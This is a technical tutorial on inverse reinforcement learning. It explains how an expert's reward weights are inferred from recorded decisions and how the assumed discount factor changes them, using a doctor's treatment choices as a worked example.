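# Recovering an expert's reward weights with inverse reinforcement learning, and what the discount factor changes

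## What inverse reinforcement learning infers, and what a discount factor is

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring, from a record of decisions, the reward that the decision-maker seems to pursue. In ordinary reinforcement learning, by contrast, a designer specifies the reward and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much of it as possible. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) calls the decision-maker the "expert" and the algorithm that infers the reward the "learner", following the field's convention. The expert can be a person, an animal or another program, and need not be especially skilled.

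Researchers often write the reward as a weighted sum of a few measured quantities, so recovering the reward means recovering the weights. A decision made today usually also has effects next month, and the discount factor is the number that sets how much those later effects count. The record of the expert's decisions doesn't include this number, so researchers have to assume, tune or estimate it, and the weights they recover depend on the value they use.

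### A doctor's decisions as a Markov decision process

*Learning "What-If" Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making* (Bica, Hüyük and colleagues, 2020) uses a cancer example to show how recovered weights might explain a doctor's choices. The doctor sees a patient at regular visits and decides each time whether to treat. Treatment shrinks the tumour but worsens the side effects; without treatment, the tumour grows and the side effects fade.

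The standard mathematical description of such a problem is the Markov decision process. A state, s, is the patient's condition at one visit, here the tumour's volume and the severity of the side effects. An action, a, is the doctor's choice to treat or wait. The transition probability, T(s′|s,a), is the chance that the patient will be in state s′ at the next visit if the doctor takes action a in state s. The reward, R(s,a), is the numerical score for taking action a in state s, and the discount factor, γ, sets how fast rewards lose value with delay.

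"Markov" refers to the assumption that the chances for the next visit depend only on the present state and action. This assumption fits medicine poorly, and Bica and colleagues let the doctor's choices depend on the patient's whole history. The framework still applies if the state includes all the history that matters, but this requires many more states.

A policy, π(a|s), is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. "Treat whenever the tumour exceeds a certain size" is a policy. The value of a policy from state s is the total reward it collects on average, with later rewards marked down:

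V^π(s) = E[ R(s₀,a₀) + γR(s₁,a₁) + γ²R(s₂,a₂) + … ], starting from s₀ = s

The action value, Q, is the same total when the doctor takes a particular action now and follows the policy afterwards:

Q^π(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ Σ T(s′|s,a) V^π(s′), summing over the possible next states s′

An optimal policy picks, in every state, an action with the highest Q. That action can have a lower immediate reward than another if it leaves the patient better off later. The learner therefore has to infer R from recorded choices that were based on Q. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe separating immediate rewards from future ones as the fundamental challenge of the field.

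Estimating the doctor's behaviour is comparatively easy. If every state keeps recurring, the share of visits in state s at which the doctor treated converges on π(treat|s) as the record grows, and the same kind of counting gives the transition probabilities. Inferring the reward from the policy and the transition probabilities is harder.

### What a weight means

A common simplification is to assume a linear reward:

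R(s,a) = w·φ(s,a) = w₁φ₁(s,a) + w₂φ₂(s,a) + … + w_kφ_k(s,a)

The φs are features, which are quantities that can be measured or predicted, and the ws are the reward weights. In the treatment case, Bica and colleagues use two features, the tumour volume and the side effects expected at the next visit after each action. Both weights are negative because the doctor wants both quantities to be zero. A doctor with a larger weight on tumour volume (ignoring the sign) treats more aggressively.

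In an invented example, both features are measured on a scale from 0 to 1. Treating today would leave the tumour at 0.4 and the side effects at 0.3, while waiting would leave them at 0.6 and 0.1. With weights of −0.7 on the tumour and −0.3 on side effects, treating scores −0.37 and waiting scores −0.45. If the weights are swapped, treating scores −0.33 and waiting scores −0.25. A doctor who considered only the next visit would treat in the first case and wait in the second.

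Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from choices to weights. A learner that sees this short-sighted doctor treat can conclude only that the tumour's weight is larger in magnitude. Weights of −0.51 and −0.49 fit the decision as well as −0.7 and −0.3 do. Each observed choice gives an inequality, so the learner needs many choices in different states to narrow down the ratio between the weights.

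If an expert always takes the best action, the expert's choices can reveal at most the ratio of the weights. Multiplying both weights by ten changes the scores to −3.7 and −4.5, but treatment still scores higher. Arora and Doshi note that the optimal policy stays the same under affine transformations of the reward, which multiply every reward by the same positive number or add the same constant to each. Researchers therefore set the scale by convention. Bica and colleagues cap the sum of the weights' absolute values at 1. They also rescale both features to run from 0 to 1. This matters because a weight depends on the units of its feature. A tumour volume in cubic millimetres would carry a weight a thousand times smaller than the same volume in cubic centimetres, even if the doctor's priorities were the same.

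### What the discount factor does

The calculation above stopped at the next visit, which amounts to setting γ to 0. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, so a reward ten steps away is worth 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001, of the same reward now if γ = 0.5, and about 0.90 if γ = 0.99.

| Discount factor γ | Worth after 1 step | After 10 steps | After 100 steps | Planning horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
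| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.001 | practically 0 | 2 steps |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.00003 | 10 steps |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 100 steps |

The planning horizon in the last column is the sum of the discounts, 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1−γ). A reward of 1 at every step forever therefore has a total value of 2 when γ is 0.5 and 100 when γ is 0.99, as if the expert counted that many steps in full and ignored the rest. This is a rule of thumb, because rewards beyond the horizon still count. With γ = 0.99, more than a third of the total comes after the hundredth step.

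A discount factor is hard to interpret without knowing the length of a step. With γ = 0.99, a reward a year away keeps about 0.59 of its value if each step is a weekly visit, but only about 0.03 if each step is a day. A low γ also doesn't have to mean impatience. A doctor who cares equally about every visit, but expects a 1% chance after each one that the patient will not return, discounts the future by exactly γ = 0.99 per visit.

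With a linear reward, the value of a policy is w·μ, where μ is the policy's feature expectations. These are the discounted totals of each feature over time, averaged over chance outcomes. As before, a decision to treat gives the learner an inequality, but with discounted totals in place of next-visit figures: w·μ(treat) is at least as large as w·μ(wait). Because the totals depend on the discount factor γ, changing γ changes the constraint that the same decision puts on the weights.

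Suppose a treatment's side effects arrive within weeks and its benefits over years. A doctor who declines to give it may care little about the tumour, or may care a great deal about it but discount the future steeply.

### The softmax expert

So far the expert has always taken the best action, but such an expert is hard to learn from. Cao and colleagues point out that the choices of a deterministic optimal expert do not vary smoothly with the reward or the discount factor. Changing a weight slightly may have no effect until the weight crosses a threshold and the choice flips. Real records are also less consistent, since the same doctor can treat one patient and not another when both have the same recorded state.

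The usual remedy is a softmax expert, who chooses better actions more often but not always:

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/λ) / Σ exp(Q(s,a′)/λ), summing over all available actions a′

The temperature λ sets how noisy the expert's choices are. In the example above, treating beat waiting by 0.08. With that margin, a softmax doctor treats 73% of the time at λ = 0.08, almost always at λ = 0.01, and about 52% of the time at λ = 0.8. As λ approaches zero, the doctor's choices approach those of the deterministic expert.

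The Q in this formula differs slightly from the earlier one. In the version Cao and colleagues analyse, the expert's objective includes a bonus for randomness, equal to λ times the policy's entropy, and the value of a state becomes V(s) = λ log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/λ).

Noise turns out to help the learner. Rearranging the softmax formula gives

Q(s,a) − Q(s,a′) = λ log( π(a|s) / π(a′|s) )

so the frequencies show by how much treating beats waiting, where a deterministic expert's choices would show only that it does. The scale is still open, because multiplying the weights and λ by ten leaves every probability as it was. And the margin is a margin in Q, which mixes today's reward with a discounted future. Even unlimited data of this kind leave many rewards in the running.

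An expert's choices can look random for several reasons. Econometricians assume that each action carries a private shock that the expert sees and the record omits (a remark in the consulting room, say), and that the expert always picks the best action given that shock. Machine-learning researchers more often assume the entropy bonus. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that the two accounts lead to the same Q and the same policy when the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution, a standard bell-like curve with a long right tail, of matching scale. No amount of data on states and actions could then tell them apart. The expert may also simply make mistakes. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, observe that one early method, Bayesian IRL, puts the ordinary Q into the softmax formula and so treats departures from the best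 action as mistakes.

### Where the problem came from

Two fields share this formula because they worked on the same problem for decades under different names. Before either field took it up, Bellman and Kalaba (1963), in *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*, asked which criterion functions would lead to a given optimal policy, and found ways to solve some simple cases. A year later Rudolf Kalman asked when one can recover the coefficients of a quadratic cost from the optimal control of a system. Economists took up the question in the 1970s. Thomas Sargent's 1978 work on labour demand is an early dynamic case, and in 1987 John Rust extended the standard statistical model of one-off choices to sequences of choices. That line of work, dynamic discrete choice, belongs to structural econometrics, the branch of economics that estimates preferences and beliefs from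 behaviour.

Russell (1998) introduced the problem to machine learning in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*. One of Russell's interests was computational models of human and animal behaviour, whose rewards nobody can simply write down. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, gave three algorithms and identified that any given policy is optimal under many different reward functions. The field has worked on this difficulty since.

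### Imitation, prediction and description

How much that difficulty matters depends on what one wants the reward for.

If the goal is only for a machine to do what the expert does in the same surroundings, wrong reward weights are acceptable as long as they lead to the right behaviour. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) shows that its algorithm's policy performs nearly as well as the expert's, as measured by the expert's unknown reward, even though the algorithm may never recover that reward. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is roughly of this kind. Researchers fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips and improved a global measure of route quality by 16–24%. Recommending a good route hardly requires knowing whether the function's implied dislike of hills is accurate.

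Predicting what the expert would do in a changed environment takes more than copying past behaviour. If a new drug has milder side effects, a rule copied from old records, such as a tumour size at which to begin treatment, is out of date, but the doctor's weights may still apply. Arora and Doshi credit Russell with this argument for learning rewards instead of policies. Economists know a version of it as the Lucas critique, which holds that people's decision rules change when their conditions change. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark's very high tax on new cars. The tax had varied little, so past data could not show directly what a cut would do. Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues estimated car buyers' preferences under the existing tax and then computed how the market would behave under lower ones. Such a forecast depends on having the right reward, since two rewards that fit the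 old behaviour equally well can lead to different forecasts.

Others want the weights for their own sake. A health economist may want to know what trade-off between risk and benefit is implicit in physicians' decisions, and Bica and colleagues hope that recovered weights will help to audit practice across institutions. The weights summarise how doctors in effect behave, and Bica and colleagues do not suppose that doctors actually calculate with them. This use is the most demanding because a policy can match every one of a doctor's choices and still have the wrong ratio of weights, which is what the economist wants to know. Researchers who work on aligning machines with human values have a similar need. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines the problem as a game in which a robot receives the same reward as the human but does not know at first what that reward is.

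An error in the discount factor γ affects these users differently. If a different set of weights compensates for the wrong γ and reproduces the expert's choices, the imitator loses nothing, but the auditor is misled about the expert's weights.

Much of the literature assumes that the discount factor, γ, is known. Bica and colleagues do this, and Rawat and Rust report that econometricians often do too. Zheng (2023), in *Learning the Discount Factor in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a thesis on animal behaviour, describes discounting as a part of decision-making that IRL researchers have not studied well. Here γ_E is the discount factor behind the expert's choices, and γ_L is the one the learner uses. What can the learner infer about the weights when γ_L equals γ_E, when the two differ without anyone knowing, and when the learner has to estimate γ_E from the same choices it uses to infer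 the weights?

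## How the algorithms turn demonstrations into reward weights

Most IRL algorithms take the learning discount factor, γ_L, as an input (written as γ in the formulas below). Some search for weights that make the expert's actions optimal, others for a policy that matches the expert's feature totals, and others for the weights that make the recorded choices most probable.

### Weights that make the expert's actions optimal

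Ng and Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, begin with an expert whose policy the learner knows in full and who always takes the best action. Suppose that the reward depends only on the state, so that R is a list with one number per state. Let P be the table of transition probabilities under the expert's policy, with a row for each present state and a column for each next state. The value of the expert's policy then satisfies V = R + γPV, which gives

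V = (I − γP)⁻¹R

where I is the identity matrix. The inverse matrix equals I + γP + γ²P² + …, so its entry for states s and s′ is the discounted number of visits that the expert will make to s′ after starting in s. Every row adds up to 1/(1−γ), the planning horizon.

Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, derives the optimality condition from the Bellman equation. All actions in a state earn the same immediate reward, so the best action is the one that leads to the most valuable next states on average. The expert's policy is therefore optimal if, for every other action a,

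(P − P_a)(I − γP)⁻¹R ≥ 0 in every row

where P_a holds the transition probabilities when the expert takes action a instead. The discount factor appears only in the inverse matrix. If γ is close to 0, that matrix is close to I, and the condition compares only the rewards of the next states. If γ is close to 1, it compares visits over a long future.

These inequalities are linear in R, so linear programming can find rewards that satisfy them. Dong (2026), in *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, classes the method as inverse optimisation, where the solution is known but the objective is not. But any constant reward, including R = 0, satisfies every inequality.

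The program therefore needs a rule for choosing among the rewards that pass. In lecture slides, Brown University (2024) gives the rule of maximising the sum of the left-hand sides over all states and alternative actions, minus a penalty on the size of the rewards. An upper limit on each reward stops the program from raising the objective forever by scaling R up, and the penalty pushes the reward to zero in most states. Nothing in the expert's behaviour supports this rule. Rawat and Rust report a later result showing that the rule chooses the most probable reward under the prior assumption that most rewards are near zero.

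With a linear reward, the unknowns are the k weights instead of one number per state. The learner computes (I − γP)⁻¹φ_i once for each feature φ_i, and every inequality becomes a linear condition on w. Real experts, however, may make choices that no set of weights can render optimal all at once. The usual answer is to allow violations at a price. In its quadratic form, the problem is to

minimise ½‖w‖² + C Σ ξ_j, subject to w·(μ_E − μ_j) ≥ 1 − ξ_j and ξ_j ≥ 0

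Here μ_E and μ_j are the feature expectations of the expert and the j-th alternative policy, and ξ_j is the amount by which the expert's lead over that alternative falls short of 1. The constant C sets how heavily shortfalls are penalized. This is the soft-margin support vector machine, a standard classifier, and γ enters through the feature expectations.

In 2006, Ratliff and colleagues made the margin larger for policies that differ more from the expert's, as Rawat and Rust describe. Ziebart and colleagues objected that margin methods treat the demonstration as clearly the best under one reward, even though real demonstrations are noisy and the features always miss something the expert cared about. The ξ terms only partly answer this objection. They allow for mistakes but don't assign them probabilities, so only the size of the shortfall distinguishes a near-tie from a blunder.

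### Matching the expert's feature expectations

Abbeel and Ng took a different route, which succeeds even if the weights are wrong. With a linear reward, w comes out of the discounted sum:

E[Σ γ^t R(s_t)] = E[Σ γ^t w·φ(s_t)] = w·E[Σ γ^t φ(s_t)] = w·μ

Two policies with the same feature expectations μ therefore have the same value under every set of weights, including the expert's unknown ones. The learner estimates μ_E by averaging the discounted feature totals of the recorded trajectories. Because the records are finite, it has to cut each sum off at some point. Abbeel and Ng show that stopping after log_γ(ε(1−γ)) steps introduces an error of at most ε. For ε = 0.1, that is about 44 steps at γ = 0.9 but nearly 690 at γ = 0.99, so a record of 100 visits per patient would be long enough only at γ = 0.9.

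The simpler of their two algorithms, the projection method, runs as follows:

1. Pick any policy and compute its feature expectations. Call this point μ̄.
2. Set w = μ_E − μ̄. Stop if the length of w is at most ε.
3. Find the policy that is optimal for the reward w·φ at discount factor γ.
4. Compute the feature expectations of that policy.
5. Draw a line through μ̄ and the new point, move μ̄ to the place on the line closest to μ_E, and go back to step 2.

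The learner uses the discount factor when it computes the expert's totals, when it solves for a policy in step 3, and when it computes the new totals in step 4.

In an invented example with two features and γ = 0.9, the expert's totals are (6, 3) and the first policy's are (2, 1). Subtracting the policy's totals from the expert's gives the first weights, (4, 2). Suppose the best policy for these weights collects (8, 1). The point closest to the expert on the line from (2, 1) to (8, 1) is (6, 1), and subtracting it from the expert's totals gives the next weights, (0, 2). If the best policy for those weights collects (4, 5), the same step on the line from (6, 1) to (4, 5) gives weights of (0.8, 0.4).

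The distance to the expert has fallen from 4.5 to 2 to 0.9, while the ratio of the weights has gone from 2:1 to 0:1 and back to 2:1. An equal mixture of the last two policies, which picks one by coin toss at the start and follows it throughout, collects exactly (6, 3). If only these three policies and their mixtures are available, the expert's behaviour is optimal only when the two weights are equal, and the algorithm has not tried equal weights. The w in this loop is a search direction, and there is no reason to read it as an estimate of what the expert wants.

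The guarantee concerns value. For any weights w of length at most 1,

|w·μ − w·μ_E| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖μ − μ_E‖ ≤ ε

so a policy whose totals lie within ε of the expert's also comes within ε of the expert's value, whatever the true weights are. Abbeel and Ng add that if the features miss part of the true reward, the policy's value falls short by an amount proportional to the largest missing part.

They also bound the work involved. The number of rounds grows at most in proportion to k/((1−γ)²ε²), times a logarithm, where k is the number of features. To succeed with probability 1−δ, it is enough to have

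m ≥ (2k/(ε(1−γ))²) log(2k/δ)

expert trajectories. Going from γ = 0.9 to γ = 0.99 multiplies this figure by 100 if ε stays fixed. That comparison is a little unfair to the higher γ, because total value can be as large as 1/(1−γ). The product ε(1−γ) is the error as a share of that maximum, and if the share stays fixed, the bound on m doesn't depend on γ at all.

The bound is also very conservative. With 64 features, an error of 10% of the maximum and δ = 0.05, it comes to about 100,000 trajectories. Abbeel and Ng tested the method on a grid of 128 by 128 cells with 64 features and γ = 0.99, where 30% of moves failed and sent the agent in a random direction. The method approached the expert's performance with only a few trajectories, while methods that copied the expert's actions needed far more.

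In a second test, one of the authors drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles, and the algorithm reproduced every style. The weights mostly looked sensible. Collisions had a weight of −0.08 in the "nice" style and +0.23 in the "nasty" one, where the driver tried to hit other cars. But in the style "drive in the middle lane, ignoring all other cars", the left lane got a weight of −0.28 and the right lane −0.51, although the driver had used neither lane and had stated no preference between them.

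Steps 3 and 4 also require a model or simulator for trying out new policies. Bica and colleagues adapt the approach to patient histories, where nobody can try out a policy.

### Maximum entropy

Many policies can share the same feature expectations. Ziebart and colleagues proposed in 2010 to choose the most random of them, on the principle that the learner should assume no more structure than the data require. Their method, maximum causal entropy IRL, is in Rawat and Rust's notation to

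maximise E[−Σ γ^t log π(a_t|s_t)], subject to μ(π) = μ_E

The solution is the softmax expert with λ = 1. For a linear reward, *Interaction-limited Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives this expert's action value as

Q(s,a) = w·φ(s,a) + γ Σ T(s′|s,a) V(s′), summing over next states s′

where V is the log-sum of exp(Q), as before.

Each weight is the Lagrange multiplier on the constraint that the policy match the expert on one feature. To find the weights, the learner starts from a guess, solves the equations for Q and V, computes the feature expectations of the resulting policy, and changes the weights by a small multiple of μ_E − μ(π). If the expert collects more of a feature than the policy does, that feature's weight goes up. The discount factor enters at the same places as in the projection method, but here the final w is an estimate of the expert's reward weights.

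Rawat and Rust present this procedure as equivalent to maximum likelihood, which picks the weights that make the recorded choices most probable. For finite-horizon problems without discounting, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) prove in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the two methods agree given unlimited data. With finite data, their result guarantees exact agreement only when transitions are deterministic.

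The difference comes from luck in the recorded outcomes. If a few tumours shrink by chance, the recorded tumour total falls, and feature matching attributes the drop to the doctor's priorities. Maximum likelihood avoids this error because it scores each choice given the state the patient had actually reached. However, feature matching is a convex problem, so the search can't get stuck in a false optimum, while Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that maximum likelihood is not convex in general.

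Discounting also makes feature matching differ from ordinary maximum likelihood. Differentiating the softmax formula shows that, apart from chance variation, μ_E − μ(π) is the gradient of a likelihood that weights the decision at step t by γ^t. With γ = 0.9, feature matching therefore gives a patient's twentieth visit about 14% of the weight of the first, while an ordinary likelihood weights them equally. If the model is right, both methods converge to the same reward weights as the data grow, but if it is wrong, they can converge to different ones.

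### Do maximum entropy methods assume a myopic expert?

Cao and colleagues remark that many IRL methods tacitly assume that the expert is myopic, meaning that the expert looks only at the immediate reward. If so, γ would have no influence on what these methods infer. The remark is about an older model, which assigns a probability to each whole trajectory τ:

P(τ) ∝ Π T(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t) exp(R(s_t,a_t)), multiplying over all steps t

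A softmax expert produces a trajectory with probability Π T(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t) π(a_t|s_t). Comparing the two expressions factor by factor suggests that π(a|s) is proportional to exp(R(s,a)), which contains no future rewards.

The remark doesn't apply to maximum causal entropy, where the expert's choices depend on Q, which includes γ times the value of the next state. So the expert is myopic only if γ = 0.

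It doesn't apply to the trajectory model under deterministic transitions either. *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that the trajectory model and maximum causal entropy are identical in that case, and Cao and colleagues say much the same in their appendix. The trajectory model normalises over whole trajectories, so a poor first step still gets a high probability if good continuations follow it. This equivalence holds for undiscounted rewards. If the reward at step t is multiplied by γ^t inside the exponential, the model describes an expert whose temperature λ rises by a factor of 1/γ at every step. With γ = 0.9, λ is about ten times as high after 22 steps, which makes the expert's choices much noisier.

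When transitions are random, the trajectory model values the future more optimistically than the softmax expert does. It uses the logarithm of the average of exp(V), where the softmax expert uses the average of V. For example, two actions might have equal immediate rewards, with one leading to a state worth 1 and the other to a state worth 0 or 2 with equal probability. The softmax expert chooses each action half the time, but the trajectory model predicts that the expert will choose the gamble 61% of the time.

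Rawat and Rust call this a risk-seeking bias. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) traces it to the entropy of whole trajectories, which includes the randomness of the transitions as well as the randomness of the expert's actions, and recommends causal entropy whenever transitions are random. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) still gives the trajectory model for random environments.

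Cao and colleagues are right in one case. Their appendix examines guided cost learning, a 2016 method that fits the trajectory model with a neural network. If transitions are random and the network can represent any reward for each state, action and time, the model can fit a softmax expert exactly only with R(s,a) = log π(a|s), up to a constant at each time step. Under this reward every state has the same value, so the expert gains nothing by looking ahead, because the immediate reward already reflects all of the expert's planning. A reward built from a few features usually can't take this form. The fitted weights are then a compromise that matches neither this myopic reward nor the expert's true reward.

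Later neural-network methods try to separate the two parts. Rawat and Rust describe adversarial IRL, introduced by Fu and colleagues in 2018, which trains one network to tell the expert's transitions from those of a learned policy. That network scores each transition by

f(s,a,s′) = g(s,a) + γh(s′) − h(s)

where g is the estimated reward and h is a shaping term meant to absorb the value of the future. The discount factor thus governs how the learner divides the score between present and future.

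### Nested fixed-point and two-step estimation

Econometricians derive the same softmax formula from private shocks, as Kang proves, and usually fit it by maximum likelihood. In Rust's nested fixed-point algorithm, an outer loop sets trial weights, and an inner loop solves the equations for Q and V with those weights and the given γ. The softmax formula then gives the probability of each recorded choice, and the outer loop adjusts the weights to increase the product of those probabilities.

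The inner loop takes most of the computation, especially for a patient expert, whose discount factor γ is close to 1. The simplest way to solve for V is to apply its equation repeatedly, which multiplies the error by γ each time. Reducing the error a thousandfold takes 66 passes at γ = 0.9 and 688 at γ = 0.99. Newton's method needs only a few steps whatever the discount factor, but the work per step grows with the cube of the number of states. Rawat and Rust mention a 2026 method by Oğuz and Bray that avoids the inner loop, with reported speed-ups of up to a thousandfold.

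In 1993, Hotz and Miller introduced a two-step estimator that avoids solving the decision problem again for every set of weights. It uses the record of the expert's behavior to determine how the expert acts in later states.

In the first step, the learner estimates the policy π̂ and the transition probabilities T̂ from the record. It then computes discounted features for every state and action:

F(s,a) = φ(s,a) + γ Σ T̂(s′|s,a) π̂(a′|s′) F(s′,a′), summing over next states s′ and actions a′

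F(s,a) gives the feature expectations of taking action a in state s and behaving like the expert afterwards. A similar equation gives B(s,a), the discounted value of the expert's future private shocks. B(s,a) doesn't depend on the weights. With k features, there are k + 1 systems of linear equations, which only need to be solved once.

In the second step, the learner fits

π(a|s) ∝ exp(w·F(s,a) + B(s,a))

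This is a logit regression, the standard statistical model for a choice among options, with the discounted features as explanatory variables and the reward weights as coefficients. Suppose treating a patient lowers the discounted tumour total by 2 and raises the discounted side effects by 1. With weights of −0.7 and −0.3, and ignoring B, the log-odds of treating are 1.4 − 0.3 = 1.1, so the doctor treats 75% of the time. The regression finds the weights whose predictions best fit the record.

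The recorded choices and the estimates π̂ and T̂ don't depend on the discount factor γ. If the learner tries a different γ, it recomputes F and B and reruns the regression, and the weights change because the explanatory variables have changed.

The shortcut is noisy because π̂ is a poor estimate at a state that appears only three times in the record, and the error passes into F and B. Rawat and Rust describe a remedy by Aguirregabiria and Mira, who use the fitted weights to compute a better policy estimate and then repeat the second step. If the repetitions converge, they give the same answer as the nested fixed-point algorithm. In 2025 work that Rawat and Rust also survey, Adusumilli and Eckardt estimate F and B directly from observed transitions with a regression method from reinforcement learning, so the learner no longer needs T̂. They then correct the second step for errors made in the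 first.

### Classification, regression and rates of convergence

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) reduces the task to standard machine-learning tools without assuming a linear reward. A classifier first learns to predict the expert's action from the state, which gives π̂. In the simplest version, the user also names an action whose reward is known to be zero in every state, such as waiting. Repeated regressions then solve

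Q(s,a) = log π̂(a|s) + γ E[Q(s′,wait)]

and the reward is R(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Q(s,wait). This Q is an auxiliary quantity, different from the expert's own action value. The classifier doesn't use γ at all, so a user who doubts the discount factor can keep the classifier and repeat only the regressions.

In the experiments, this method recovered rewards more accurately than DeepPQR, an earlier neural-network method that takes the same approach, and was more robust when there were many actions or the zero-reward action was rare. Both methods depend on the user's assumption about that action. In the treatment example, waiting lets the tumour grow, so its reward is negative. A learner that sets that reward to zero would still reproduce the doctor's behaviour perfectly but would get the reward wrong. The 2025 method allows other assumptions, such as a known average reward under standard care, which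 past outcome data might supply.

Some users need only the classifier. The reward log π̂(a|s) already fits the behaviour, and the paper proves that it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does, provided that the transitions and γ stay the same. The regressions are for users who want to interpret the reward, or to predict behaviour under different transitions or a different γ.

Other recent work is about how quickly the estimates improve with more data. In earlier bounds for IRL, the gap between learner and expert shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of expert trajectories. For linear rewards, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the statistical distance (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) between the expert's trajectories and the learned policy's approaches the minimum the features allow at a rate of 1/n. The squared error in the weights falls at the same rate, so halving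 the error itself takes four times as many trajectories. When transitions are deterministic and the model is correct, no method can improve on the rate for the weights by more than logarithmic factors.

Their measure of error counts the error in each combination of weights according to how strongly that combination affects behaviour. Error in a combination that leaves behaviour unchanged adds nothing to the total, so the estimated weights can be far from the expert's in that direction even as the measured error goes to zero. Because these results assume a fixed number of steps and no discounting, they don't show how the error depends on γ.

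For discounted problems, Rawat and Rust cite a 2025 guarantee for GLADIUS, a method by Kang and colleagues that trains separate neural networks for Q and for the expected value of the next state. If the networks can represent the true functions, the method's error shrinks in proportion to 1/T + 1/N, where T is the number of training steps and N is the number of observations. Like the simplest version of the classification method, GLADIUS needs an action whose reward the user already knows.

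## A worked example: the same choices read with a low and a high discount factor

All of these algorithms return weights for whatever discount factor the user supplies. One simple decision, repeated over many patients, shows how much the weights can change with the discount factor.

A doctor either treats or waits. Treating causes one unit of side effects now and brings one unit of benefit k steps later. Waiting does neither, and everything else goes on the same way whichever the doctor chooses. Let w_b be the weight on the benefit and w_c the size of the weight on the side effects. Both are positive here, and they sum to 1. Compared with waiting, treating is worth w_b·γ^k − w_c, so a softmax expert treats with log-odds

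log( π(treat) / π(wait) ) = (w_b·γ^k − w_c) / λ

The learner knows that λ = 0.1, but it doesn't know the weights or the expert's discount factor, γ_E.

### Two sets of weights for one record

Suppose the benefit takes five steps to arrive, and the doctor treats exactly half of a very large number of patients. The log-odds are then zero, so w_b·γ⁵ = w_c whatever the value of λ. This gives

w_b / w_c = 1/γ⁵, and therefore w_b = 1/(1 + γ⁵)

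If the learner assumes γ = 0.99, then γ⁵ = 0.951 and the weights are 0.513 on the benefit and 0.487 on the side effects. If it assumes γ = 0.5, then γ⁵ = 0.031 and the weights are 0.970 and 0.030. The first result describes a doctor who values the two outcomes about equally and discounts the future only slightly. The second describes a doctor who values the benefit 32 times as much as the side effects but discounts it steeply. Both sets of weights predict treatment exactly half the time, so data from more patients of the same kind can't help the learner choose between them.

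A treatment rate of 70% would have ruled out γ = 0.5, assuming the doctor didn't like side effects. With that discount factor, even a doctor who gave side effects no weight would treat only 58% of these patients. *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (Hao, Kasahara and Shimotsu, 2025) uses economic assumptions in a similar way. For example, if theory implies that a payoff rises with some variable, that rules out any discount factor that would make the payoff fall.

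### The same weights at a shorter delay

Suppose a new version of the drug brings the benefit after one step instead of five. With γ = 0.99, the value of treating is 0.5126 × 0.99 − 0.4874 = 0.020. Dividing by λ gives log-odds of 0.20, so the doctor would treat about 55% of the time. With γ = 0.5, the value is 0.9697 × 0.5 − 0.0303 = 0.455 and the log-odds are 4.55, so the doctor would treat about 99% of the time. The forecast of how often the doctor will use the new drug therefore depends heavily on which set of weights is right.

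Suppose the doctor does treat 99% of the patients who get the new drug. That rules out γ = 0.99, but it doesn't establish γ = 0.5. Substituting w_b = 1/(1 + γ⁵) into the log-odds for k = 1 gives

10·(γ − γ⁵) / (1 + γ⁵)

This expression is zero at both γ = 0 and γ = 1. When γ is close to 1, the two weights are almost equal, so getting the benefit four steps earlier hardly matters. When γ is close to 0, the side effects have almost no weight, but neither does a benefit even one step away. As γ goes from 0 to 1, the predicted treatment rate rises from 50% to a peak of 99.2% at γ ≈ 0.61, then falls back to 50%. Every rate between 50% and 99.2% therefore fits two discount factors.

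If the doctor treated 99% of the patients, the candidate discount factors are γ = 0.5 and γ ≈ 0.70. With γ = 0.70, the weights are about 0.856 and 0.144, and the value of treating is 0.856 × 0.70 − 0.144 = 0.455, as before. If the doctor had treated 55% of the patients, the candidates would have been γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.02.

The problem also arises in fuller models. *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring and Daljord, 2018) constructs an example in which an expert has two actions and three states. The expert picks one of the actions 50% of the time in one state and 49% in another, although that action's immediate reward is the same in both. Discount factors of 0.34 and 0.95 both explain this difference exactly, because a larger difference in future value can make up for the lower discount factor.

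With a finite record, the treatment example narrows γ only to a range, rather than to the two candidates. Every γ from 0.50 to 0.70 gives a predicted treatment rate between 98.9% and 99.2%, and it would take roughly 5,000 patients to distinguish the ends of that γ range from the middle.

### A third delay

The table shows how often the doctor should treat at several delays. All three rows use weights that fit the original record, where k = 5.

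| γ | w_b | w_c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 55% | 54% | 52% | 50% | 44% |
| 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.14 | 99% | 94% | 82% | 50% | 23% |
| 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 99% | 89% | 71% | 50% | 43% |

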